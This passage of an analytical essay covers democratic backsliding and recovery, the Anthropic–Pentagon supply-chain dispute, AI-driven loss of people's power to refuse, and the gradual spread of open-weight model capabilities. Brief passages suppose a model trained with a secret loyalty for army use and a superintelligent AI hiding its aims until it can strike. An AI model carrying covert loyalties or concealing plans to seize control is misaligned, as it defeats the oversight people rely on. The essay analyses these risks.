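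Somer and McCoy's clearest case is Turkey's constitutional referendum of 2010. The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) put 26 amendments to voters as a single package. Most were uncontroversial improvements, such as stronger civil liberties and collective bargaining for civil servants. A few would let the government pack the judiciary with loyalists, which it denied wanting to do.

Many voters who wanted democratic reform were cautioners. They considered each amendment separately, decided that the good ones outweighed the bad, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists considered the judicial amendments together with the government's partisan appointments, its polarising speeches and the party's Islamist background. They thought the damage could be irreversible, and some called for a general strike or a boycott of the vote. Some strategic alarmists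 also distrusted the government but voted yes, hoping that a friendly result would keep it on a democratic path and fearing that a defeat would make it more authoritarian. The package passed, but nobody could tell from the result how many Turks were worried, because some of the worried had voted yes and others wanted to stay at home.

Putting all the amendments to one vote also meant that opponents would have needed much stronger evidence of the government's bad intentions to defeat the judicial ones. Suppose a voter values the uncontroversial amendments at 10 and the official purpose of the judicial ones at 1, but expects a loss of 100 if the government packs the courts. In a separate vote on the judicial amendments, the voter should vote no if the chance of court-packing is above 1%. With the package, the voter should vote no only if it is above 11%.

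Turkey's later decline makes the alarmists look right, but the cautioners had to decide in 2010 without knowing it would happen. How dramatic a change looked would not have been a reliable guide either. Somer and McCoy point out that Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union seemed much more consequential than the Turkish package and split the country bitterly, yet posed no imminent threat to democracy. A better test is whether a change weakens the people who could later reverse it. The judicial amendments could do that if the government used them as its critics feared, whereas British voters could still elect a government that wanted to rejoin.

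Disagreement tends to shrink as the threat becomes clearer. Venezuela's opposition parties, which had spent years divided over boycotts and elections, united in 2015 and won a supermajority in the legislature. By then the country's democracy had been eroding for about 15 years. Waiting for agreement can use up much of the time available to respond, even when every group noticed the first steps.

### One dispute in two courts

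Courts have their own reasons for judging steps one at a time, as a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows. The case doesn't settle the disagreement over whether either side was entrenching itself.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept those terms, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's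 products within 180 days.

Hegseth had made two designations under two statutes, which led to separate cases, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March. In August the court found it unconstitutional because it retaliated against the company for its speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

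The government's case concerned security and who decides how the military uses AI. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute. The majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as part of that risk. When the court refused in April to pause the designation, according to MeriTalk, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. One could also argue that an elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide what its armed forces may lawfully do.

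Anthropic replied that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude. Its lawyer told the court in May that Hegseth had a duty to try less intrusive measures before using a label normally reserved for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors are now less certain about what makes them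 a risk.

After the California ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling had no bearing on the case there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). This argument is legally respectable, because the statutes have different conditions and a judge who ruled on a general impression of the government's conduct would be going beyond the case. But each court therefore ruled on only one designation, and neither had the job of deciding what the contract demand, the deadline, the two designations and the removal order amounted to together.

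Even a court that had considered the whole sequence of events might not have found it any clearer, because the same events fit two opposing accounts. Anthropic's supporters can see a government punishing a company for setting conditions, which other suppliers will notice. The government's supporters can see a company trying to control how the military uses a tool it has come to depend on. Each side thinks the other is gaining unchecked power.

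The litigation is also evidence that oversight was working. One court ruled against the government, an appeals judge dissented in the other case, and Anthropic could keep appealing. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

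The case did not move very fast, however. The judges agreed in April that it needed a speedy decision, but the 180 days for removing Claude ran out on 2 September, 23 days before the ruling, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. The department can buy Claude again, so the order was not a point of no return. If it had been irreversible, a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late.

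### When waiting is right

Early alarms can also do damage, because the people who raise them often stand to gain, as an opposition party does if voters remove the government. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Miller in which the opposition receives an imperfect private signal about whether the leader is subverting democracy and can then call a protest. Because the opposition takes office if the protest succeeds, it is tempted to call one even when the signal is reassuring. A leader who expects protests regardless has less reason to respect democracy. In this model, a public that is more willing to mobilise for democracy can therefore make democracy less stable.

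The harm from false alarms depends on how common dangerous leaders are. Jelnov models a radical opposition that protests against every restrictive policy. When a dictatorial leader is unlikely, this opposition can leave voters worse off, because they learn nothing from a protest that would have happened anyway. When such a leader is likely, constant protest can help by deterring the restrictive policy. But alarmists and cautioners disagree about how likely such a leader is. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, sides with those who think the alarm about backsliding goes beyond the objective evidence, at least for the world as a whole.

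Warnings can also discourage the people they are meant to mobilize. After Venezuela's opposition denounced the 2004 recall vote as fraudulent, it struggled to get its own supporters to vote in local elections later that year, according to Somer and McCoy. People who believe the count is fixed have little reason to vote. Turkish opposition politicians, by contrast, insist in public that elections are winnable and admit only in private how unfair they have become. This may have slowed Turkey's decline, though it hasn't stopped it, and citizens who rely on these politicians for warnings hear a milder account than the politicians believe.

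Somer and McCoy suggest that agreeing on how to interpret the threat may matter even more than interpreting it correctly. That is good advice if oppositions usually fail because they are divided, as Venezuela's did for years. It is riskier when the shared interpretation is wrong. If some of the government's critics urge caution during a false alarm, the public still has someone to believe when a later warning is true.

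## Whether late reversal is possible, and what AI may change

Waiting for better evidence is less dangerous if people can still undo entrenchment late. The ten-step example made that look unlikely, but its numbers were invented. Political scientists have studied real episodes of countries moving away from democracy, and about half ended with the country moving back.

### How often countries turn back

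Nord, a researcher at V-Dem, counts 198 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a country moved substantially towards autocracy. In 102 of them, or 52%, the country then reversed course. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) explains the method behind an earlier version of this count. That version used data up to 2022 and an index from 0 to 1 that covers things like fair elections and freedom of speech. A fall had to total at least 0.10 to count, and it was considered reversed if a rise of at least 0.10 began within five years of its end.

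The average reversed episode lasted nine years. The index fell for 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and then rose for 3.7. In 93% of the reversals, the country returned to roughly its old level or exceeded it.

Repair therefore took about 1.3 times as long as the damage, even excluding the years spent at the lowest point. At that ratio, someone in the invented finance ministry case would have to notice the entrenchment before month 21 instead of month 32.

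The 52% figure is probably too hopeful for gradual entrenchment, because it covers such varied episodes. In the earlier version, 54 of the 98 reversals began in countries that were already autocracies, and 48 ended in autocracy. The list includes Denmark's recovery from German occupation and several military coups. Nord and colleagues expect a short coup to be easier to undo than a slow dismantling, because a new government can reopen the parliament and the courts before they lose their institutional memory. Slow dismantling also damages the organisations that would reverse it.

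Of the 99 episodes in V-Dem's data that began in democracies, roughly 80% led to a breakdown, meaning that the country became an autocracy by V-Dem's measure. But in 46% of the 99, democracy broke down and then returned, on average within five years of the start of the decline. Only nine countries stopped the decline before a breakdown, eight of them in the past thirty years. So a breakdown is often not the point of no return, although these figures still include coups and invasions.

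### Four recoveries in 25 countries

Somer and McCoy looked only at slow declines under elected governments, and their results are much bleaker. Of 25 countries that have backslid since 1990, four have regained their original level of democracy: Sri Lanka, Czechia, Guatemala and Poland. Only Sri Lanka had stayed at that level for more than five years, and Czechia's 2025 election returned to power Andrej Babiš, who had led its earlier backsliding. Nine were still declining, six had started to recover and then slipped again, and six had begun to recover only recently.

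Both counts use V-Dem's data, so the difference comes mostly from definitions. Somer and McCoy required a decline of at least five years, while the average reversed episode in Nord and colleagues' count had only 2.9 years of decline. Somer and McCoy also left out any country whose score fell by more than 0.084 in a year, the average yearly fall in a coup. They counted a recovery only if the score returned to its original level, whereas Nord and colleagues accepted any score less than 0.10 below it. The two studies also used different V-Dem indices, but three invented countries show how much the other rules matter even with the same scores.

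| What happens to the country's score | Nord and colleagues | Somer and McCoy |
|---|---|---|
| A coup cuts it from 0.70 to 0.40 in a year, and elections restore it four years later | Reversed | Left out, because the fall was too fast |
| It slips from 0.80 to 0.56 over six years, then climbs to 0.72 | Reversed | Not recovered |
| It has fallen by 0.02 a year for twelve years and is still falling | Left out until the fall ends | Still declining |

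The third row, the 40 declines still unfinished in 2022, affects the percentages most. Leaving them out gives 98 reversals in 204 episodes, or 48%, while counting them as unreversed gives 40%. Somer and McCoy's figure of four in 25 may instead be too low, because it counts countries that may yet recover as not having recovered. If the six recent recoveries all succeed, the figure will be ten in 25.

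Somer and McCoy's definition is better for judging whether people can undo slow entrenchment. Neither count is much evidence of whether a recovery lasts. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examined 21 countries that returned to democracy after 1994. Only two, Mali and Malawi, held their new level for five years, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth. Five of the other returns were too recent to judge, and the test was strict, since a later fall of just over 0.05 counted as failure. But about four in five returns before 1994 passed the same test.

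Bianchi and colleagues blame this partly on the people and laws that an autocratic government leaves behind. They also point out that a winning opposition has little reason to give up the extra powers it inherits.

### Is ten years too late?

V-Dem's researchers consider it "close to impossible" to reverse a democratic decline after ten years. They write that no democracy that broke down has regained its earlier level after a decline lasting more than a decade, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

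Part of this pattern comes from what Nord and colleagues count as a reversal. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and fell in 1983, but the recovery began six years after the decline had ended, one year too late to count. They treat it as a new move to democracy, and do the same with Ghana's return to elections in 1992 and with most of the countries that became freer when the Soviet Union collapsed. This makes sense for studying resistance to a recent decline, but somebody asking whether people ever escape a long-established autocracy would want to include Argentina.

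The rule doesn't explain everything, because a twelve-year decline followed quickly by a recovery would have counted, and V-Dem found at most one. Another explanation is that the governments still in place after ten years were the hardest to remove all along. In a hypothetical group of 100 backsliding countries, half have clumsy leaders and a 30% chance each year of reversing the decline, and half have skilful leaders and a 2% chance. The average chance in the first year is 16%. After ten years about 42 countries are still backsliding, nearly all with skilful leaders, and the average chance is about 3%, even though the opposition's chance hasn't changed in any single country.

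This affects how urgent it is to act. If delay makes reversal harder, as it does when a government fills another court seat every year, acting early helps a lot. If some governments were always going to be hard to remove, acting early helps less than the averages suggest, and acting late is less hopeless. Both are probably partly true, and averages over many countries can't separate their effects.

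### How Hungary's government lost

Hungary was well past the ten-year mark when its voters removed the government. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution on its own. It had not campaigned on a new constitution but soon passed one without a referendum, then expanded the Constitutional Court, appointed loyalists and rewrote the election law, according to Reason's *With Viktor Orban Gone, Will Hungary Embrace Free Markets Under Peter Magyar?* (2026). *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) adds that the government had complete control of public media and broad control of commercial media, and that it captured or expelled independent universities.

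Orbán also prepared for defeat, or at least built a system that could survive it. Verfassungsblog's *Péter Magyar’s Cincinnatus Moment* (2026) notes that many senior officials had very long terms, so they would stay in office under the next government. Talking Points Memo's *Hungary’s Creep Toward Autocracy Helped Inspire Trump* says an opposition that won only a simple majority would have been "in office but out of power".

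On 8 April 2026 Somer and McCoy published their count, which listed Hungary among the nine countries still declining. V-Dem's 2026 report also listed it as moving towards autocracy, according to bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*. Both described the past and did not forecast the election. But RevDem's *Constitutional Enthusiasm in Hungary* (2026) reports that many analysts had almost given up on Hungary's return to democracy.

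Four days later Orbán lost. With 98.9% of the votes counted, Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, had 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, according to *Elections in Hungary* by the Polish research institute OSW. Fidesz and its ally had 38% and 55 seats. Turnout was a record, at about 79%. Orbán congratulated Magyar after the preliminary results. Later accounts put Tisza's share of the seats at 70 or 71%.

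Tisza won such a large majority because Hungary's electoral system gives the winning party a big bonus in seats. Sadurski points out that the result was almost a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz turned 54% of the vote into about 68% of the seats. In the ten-step example, every step raised the vote share the opposition needed, whereas the Hungarian bonus went to whichever party came first. It protected Fidesz while it was the most popular party, and then gave the opposition the seats it needed to rewrite the constitution.

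The contest was unfair, because Fidesz had most of the media and the resources of the state behind it. But some methods of entrenchment depend on the ruler staying popular, and those methods can fail all at once.

### What the new government has and has not undone

The new government took office on 12 May, according to Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026). Magyar had told the president, the chief prosecutor, the constitutional judges and the heads of several courts and agencies to leave by the end of the month. Népszava's *Fékek, ellensúlyok és hármas alá* (2026) reported that none had left by the deadline.

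So Tisza amended the constitution. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and its ally boycotting the vote, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). It set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges and a 12-year limit for members of parliament. It also ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally, citing a "serious loss of confidence", as The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026) reported. Sulyok signed it on 18 July, and parliament later voted 140 to 6 to replace him with András Baka, a former chief justice.

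Other officials followed. By 27 July the chief prosecutor had resigned, according to HVG's *Magyar Péter a parlamentben Orbánról* (2026). In September parliament elected five constitutional judges, all Tisza nominees, to nine-year terms, and Fidesz called the procedure illegitimate, according to Alfahir's *Új kormány, új élet?* (2026). OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026) describes these months as Hungary's most significant political shift since 2010.

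Even with the five new judges, those without ties to Fidesz would not have a majority on the 15-member Constitutional Court, according to Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026). Judges from the Orbán era could therefore still outvote the newcomers five months after a landslide. Tisza could overrule them by amending the constitution again, but a government with a smaller majority would have had to accept their rulings.

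Tisza had also not changed how these judges are chosen. A party with two-thirds of the seats can still nominate and elect them on its own, which is how Fidesz captured the court. Sereg (2026), in *A Tisza-kormány változatlanul hagyná a sokat bírált alkotmánybíró-jelölési rendszert*, reports that the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, said the government's draft law on the court would not do enough to restore its independence. Népszava did not question the new judges' qualifications, but a later two-thirds majority could choose worse judges by the same procedure.

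Money and staff may be harder to replace than judges. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a hollowed-out state with an empty treasury. The European Union had frozen about €18 billion in funds for Hungary over the rule of law and corruption, which gives the new government a strong reason to continue its reforms. The government was due to start drafting a new constitution in September, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Hungary's Next Steps*.

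Magyar's critics and supporters both worry about his methods. Orbán's appointees can block the government's reforms if they stay in place, but removing them by constitutional amendment repeats what Orbán did, as The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary’s New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* explains. Jaraczewski's *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026) calls the removals perilous but necessary. In ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele warns that Magyar could take over Orbán's machinery and become the next dictator. She says the real task is to build a system that can replace Magyar too.

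By that standard, the removals matter less than the rules Tisza leaves in place. The limit on parliamentary terms will eventually apply to Tisza's own members, but the unchanged rules for choosing judges don't restrain the party while it holds two-thirds of the seats.

### A point of no return that was hard to see

The argument that Hungary had passed its point of no return years before looked much weaker on 12 April 2026 than it had the previous day, although the courts had not changed. Until then, a careful observer could have pointed out that Hungary's decline had lasted longer than almost any that a democracy had recovered from, and that the people who could have stopped it in court owed their jobs to the government.

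The size of Tisza's victory mattered because changing the constitution takes 133 seats, and Tisza had 138 in the nearly complete count. With six fewer it would still have formed a government, but Sulyok could have stayed in office and the judges could have served out their terms. Poland's government has been in a similar position since 2023, without a supermajority and blocked by a hostile president, according to Social Europe's *Hungary’s Long Road from Electoral Autocracy to Plural Democracy*. Yet Somer and McCoy count Poland among their four recoveries. A country's score can apparently recover while the previous government's appointees are still blocking the new government's laws.

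Whether Hungary had reached a point of no return therefore depended on how many seats the opposition would win. A simple majority might have been too weak to make repairs that a two-thirds majority could make in a summer, and nobody knew before the election whether Tisza would win a simple majority, two-thirds, or neither.

One surprising defeat doesn't show that entrenched governments are usually fragile. If ten such governments each independently had only a 10% chance of losing their next election, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one of them lost. Hungary also hasn't yet met either study's test for a recovery, let alone sustained one for five years. But the election does show that a government can be voted out after 16 years of changing the rules in its own favour. People who treat "too late" as a certainty rather than a probability may give up when they still have a chance.

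### Why AI could make the record a poor guide

Nearly all of these reversals happened when rulers needed the cooperation of many people. V-Dem's researchers credit the reversals to different combinations of courts, elections, opposition parties and mass protest. Independent election authorities and fair elections played a role in almost half of those between 2000 and 2023. These checks all depend on people who may refuse an order, such as a judge who rules against the government, an official who reports the true count, or a soldier who won't fire on a crowd. Venezuela's government survived the oil strike by dismissing large numbers of workers, but it then had to run the oil industry without them.

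*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that AI could remove this dependence without anyone planning it. People have influence over their societies partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't function without them. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers educated and healthy, and one that relies on conscripts has a reason to keep them reasonably loyal.

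If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, companies and governments will replace people one task at a time. Each replacement may be sensible, and organizations that hold back may lose to rivals that don't. As these organizations need people less, they will face less pressure to look after people's interests. People with less economic weight also have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their economic position. Kulveit and co-authors conclude that humanity could lose its influence permanently, even if no AI system rebels and no dictator seizes power.

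Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, is more worried about who ends up in control. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she argues that automation could give enormous power to the few people who command large AI workforces, while most people's labour loses its value. Some might take power deliberately, but they might also gain it through economic growth, or because AI damages the public's ability to understand what is going on and organise against it.

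The two arguments lead to different problems for anyone attempting a reversal. In Hadshar's, a small group benefits from the new arrangement and will defend it, but opponents know whom to bargain with or remove. In Kulveit and co-authors' argument, there may be nobody whose removal would reverse the change, because voters could replace the entire government and find that the new one depends on the same systems and faces the same competition.

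Simple arithmetic shows how refusal could become ineffective. Suppose a ruler stays in power as long as 70% of the state's administrative and security work gets done, all of that work is equally important, and AI systems always obey.

| Share of the work that AI does | Share of the remaining people who must refuse |
|---|---|
| None | More than 30% |
| 30% | More than 43% |
| 50% | More than 60% |
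| 60% | More than 75% |
| 70% | Even a unanimous refusal is not enough |

People lose their veto while they still do 30% of the work. Before that point, automation makes the veto harder to use, because persuading three-quarters of a workforce to risk their jobs or lives is much harder than persuading a third.

The ordinary steps of a recovery could also become harder if people lose the skills to carry them out. Hungary's parliament could fill a court seat with one vote because the country still had qualified lawyers. In the hypothetical finance ministry case, a new government could reopen the audit office just as easily, but it might find that nobody had investigated a complicated contract without the AI system for ten years. It would then have to use the AI system to check its own work, or train people while the ministry kept spending.

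### Objections

The table's weakest assumption is that all work is equally important. If the AI systems depend on a few hundred technicians to keep the data centres running, those technicians could stop the government even when AI does 95% of everything else. Automation would then leave the power to refuse with fewer people, and a ruler can pay, watch or threaten a few hundred people far more easily than a few hundred thousand.

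Another objection is that people can have power without being needed for work. Pensioners do very little paid work, and governments still compete for their votes. In Hungary, Magyar beat Orbán without threatening a strike. But a vote removes a government only if the loser leaves, and a leader who wants to stay after losing needs the police and the army to go along with it. Orbán accepted defeat, so the police and the army never had to choose. Even if AI doesn't change elections, it might change what happens when a defeated leader refuses to leave.

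AI systems might also refuse illegal orders if developers trained them to, and a model that did so reliably might be a better safeguard than a frightened official. This seems to me the most hopeful of the objections, but it depends on who controls the training. A government that owns a model's weights could train the refusals away. A private supplier can set conditions, but the government may then try to drop the supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

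A government's opponents can use AI too. They could search public contracts for corruption, organise across a large country, or run the kind of campaign that only a ruling party can afford today. Open-weight models would help, since the government couldn't switch them off. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the advantage comes from having any capable model, and how much from having the most computing power. If computing power matters more, a government that can run a million copies of a model may still prevail over an opposition that can run a thousand.

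These objections make the danger conditional, but none of them shows that it is imaginary. V-Dem's figures remain relevant wherever rulers still need the cooperation of many people who might refuse, which is nearly everywhere today. The figures become less reliable as that need declines.

### Why a date for the threshold means little

It is tempting to calculate when that will happen. Let $n$ be the share of the state's work that a ruler needs done, and suppose that the share people do falls by a fraction $r$ every year, starting from all of it. Even a unanimous refusal stops being enough after

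$$t=\frac{\ln(1-n)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

years. If $n$ is 70% and $r$ is 15%, the answer is about 7 years. If $r$ is only 5%, it is 23 years. If $n$ is 90%, the same two rates give 14 and 45 years.

None of these inputs is absurd, but the formula gives dates almost four decades apart. It also assumes that replacement continues at a steady rate, that no group of workers is indispensable, and that the AI systems never refuse. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the date could move further or there might be no such date. A published forecast with a more complex model would still need estimates of $n$ and $r$, and the extra equations wouldn't improve those estimates.

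Researchers could measure $r$ by recording which tasks a ministry or an army has handed over to AI and whether its staff could still take them back. Measuring $n$ is much harder, because even rulers often learn how many refusals they can survive only when people start refusing.

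## When proliferation is gradual and seizure of power is sudden

A ruler who can stay in power however many people refuse to obey could take complete control in a night, without ten years of small legal changes. Dangerous abilities can spread for years without any developer publishing a model. The comparison between sudden release and gradual entrenchment covers neither case. It also conflates how abrupt a change is with whether outsiders can see it happen.

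| | Proliferation | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and visible | A developer publishes a model's weights | Armed machines or soldiers seize the parliament |
| Sudden and hidden | A thief copies the weights of a hosted model | Somebody trains a secret loyalty into a model that the army will use |
| Gradual and visible | Rivals catch up and prices fall | A government announces one appointment or contract after another |
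| Gradual and hidden | A competitor copies a model's outputs through fake accounts | AI advisers slowly tilt what officials and voters read |

"Visible" means only that outsiders can see the change, and they may still disagree about whether it is an error. The hypothesis that institutions see releases too late and miss entrenchment comes from comparing published weights with announced appointments. Hidden cases are harder for an oversight body than either of these. Theft, for example, is in some ways worse than publication. The developer can't delete the copies in either case, but publication also gives the model to defenders, while a theft that nobody notices for six months gives only the thief use of it during that time.

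### How an ability spreads without a release

Commey treats this kind of proliferation as a waiting time. Someone who wants the abilities of a withheld model might develop them independently, steal the weights, train another model on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival to release something as good. Each route has a rate per year, and if the routes are independent, the rates add up. With a total rate of $r$, the chance of having an adequate substitute by time $t$ is

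$$1-e^{-rt}.$$

Publishing the weights gives everybody the ability at once, so it adds only the chance that they would still lack a substitute at time $t$, which is $e^{-rt}$. In Commey's baseline, $r$ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for the many scattered people and organisations that defend computer systems. Within a year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute anyway. Release therefore raises the adversaries' chance of having the ability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50, so withholding the model holds the defenders back more. The baseline also assumes that the model is a little more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95). Weighted by usefulness, the gains are 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so the defenders still gain slightly more.

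Commey chose these rates for illustration, and other rates reverse the result. If adversaries find substitutes at 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' abilities as to defenders'. Opportunistic attackers, who would never steal weights or train a model themselves, have almost no other way to get the ability, so release gives them nearly all of it. A state that already has an equivalent model, by contrast, loses none of its own abilities if the model is withheld, while defenders may lose a useful tool. The case for withholding therefore has to rest on stopping other people.

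The sum of the rates also shows why gradual proliferation is hard for one institution to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that the adversaries' 0.95 consists of 0.40 for rival releases, 0.30 for copying outputs, 0.15 for independent development and 0.10 for theft. Perfect security against theft would reduce the share with a substitute after a year from 61% to 57%. Ending all copying of outputs would reduce it to 48%, but that is difficult because a copier can pass for many ordinary customers. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote in a joint report that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

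Commey's smooth curve leaves out events that affect everyone at once. When Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3, everybody with suitable hardware got the same substitute on the same day. Proliferation that looks gradual over several years can consist largely of other people's sudden releases.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, provides the most direct measurement of how quickly rivals catch up, though only for cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks testing individual skills, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model released five months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

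AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The longer simulations are weaker evidence because there were only a few. The narrowing may also be partly specific to cyberattacks. The institute's December 2025 report had already put the general lag at about four to eight months, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

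Commey warns against treating the measured lag as the average wait in the formula. You can't tell from a model's publication date when a hospital's security team, or a criminal gang, will have it working. If an average wait of five and a half months did apply to everybody, $r$ would be about 2.2, and 89% of both adversaries and defenders would have a substitute within a year.

AISI also cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by two closed ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. There is now some evidence that open models can. According to the chairmen, an American frontier developer reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous for general release only five months before. The chairmen conclude that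 nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months isn't much less than six, and the larger change is that the abilities becoming public after the lag are more dangerous.

An ability can spread because it gets cheaper, even when no new model appears. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI's testers the equivalent of about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also less capable on these simulations, but a persistent attacker may be able to make up for that with more attempts. Suppose the $85 model succeeds against some target in 1% of attempts and the $1.19 model in 0.2%. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 11 attempts with the first and 840 with the second. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with the more capable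 model and 81% with the less capable one.

### Fifteen small releases

OpenAI could defend publishing gpt-oss on the grounds that its marginal risk was small, since other open models had scored about as well. But each release becomes part of the baseline against which reviewers judge the next.

Suppose reviewers allow each release to add up to 5% to the dangerous capability already available. If every release adds the full 5%, a total of 100 rises to 105 after the first, 110.25 after the second and 208 after the fifteenth. At one release a month, the total doubles in fifteen months, even though every developer keeps to the limit and every reviewer measures correctly. A developer whose model would add 10% could also get the whole increase approved by releasing two versions that each add slightly less than 5%. Real capabilities don't fit on a single scale, but the arithmetic would apply to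 any one ability that reviewers measured.

The marginal test has a good defence. Kapoor and colleagues, whose argument Commey builds on, hold that an open model's risk can only be judged by comparison with its substitutes. Refusing the fifteenth release would leave the total at 198 instead of 208. The other fourteen models would still be on people's computers, so blaming the fifteenth developer for the whole increase would deprive users of a model without undoing the harm. The total may also exaggerate the danger, because the balance between attack and defence stays the same if each release improves both equally.

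This defence works for a decision about one release, but a government choosing a rule for all fifteen can affect the whole increase from 100 to 208. Even if each release came from a different developer and the government could stop only five of them, the total would end at 163. By the same marginal reasoning, then, blocking a particular model would achieve almost nothing, but a policy of blocking such models would achieve a lot.

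### Waiting for the first disaster

Gradual proliferation might give a warning before the worst happens. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that governments hate preparing for threats but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first real harm. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would then kill two, and the government would panic and ban open weights. But he argues that waiting for a warning would be foolish with a superintelligent AI planning a takeover, because it would hide until it was ready to strike.

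Alexander says the argument's main weakness is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval. If the interval is a year and attempts average one every two years, there is a 61% chance of no attempt and hence no warning. At five attempts a year, the chance falls below 1%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks AI-assisted hacking would get people's attention anyway.

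A ban would also come too late for the model used in the first attack, though it could stop the next release, at least where the government could enforce it against the developer. The argument therefore holds only if the warning comes early and the abilities already in circulation by then are survivable, which they might not be if one release adds a great deal.

The House chairmen cite South Korea as an early warning of this kind. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. Public reports said the attacker had used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security, running on a DeepSeek model. On 20 November the chairmen still described American businesses as increasingly adopting Chinese open models. The attack didn't produce a panic in the United States, though one attack in another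 country is a weak test of Alexander's prediction.

### Dependence on models that nobody can recall

The signatories of the July open letter presented open weights as a way to avoid dependence on a few providers, but the chairmen think Chinese open weights could create that dependence. They write that American companies adopt these models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no open alternative that matches them on price and performance. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

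The chairmen cite the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE as a precedent. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that it threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen see the same pattern in Chinese drones and write: "In each case, the warning came early. The response came far too late." If they are right about Huawei, the threat was noticed early and the delay was in $R$, the time needed to respond, which counts against the idea that institutions generally miss gradual entrenchment while they can still correct it.

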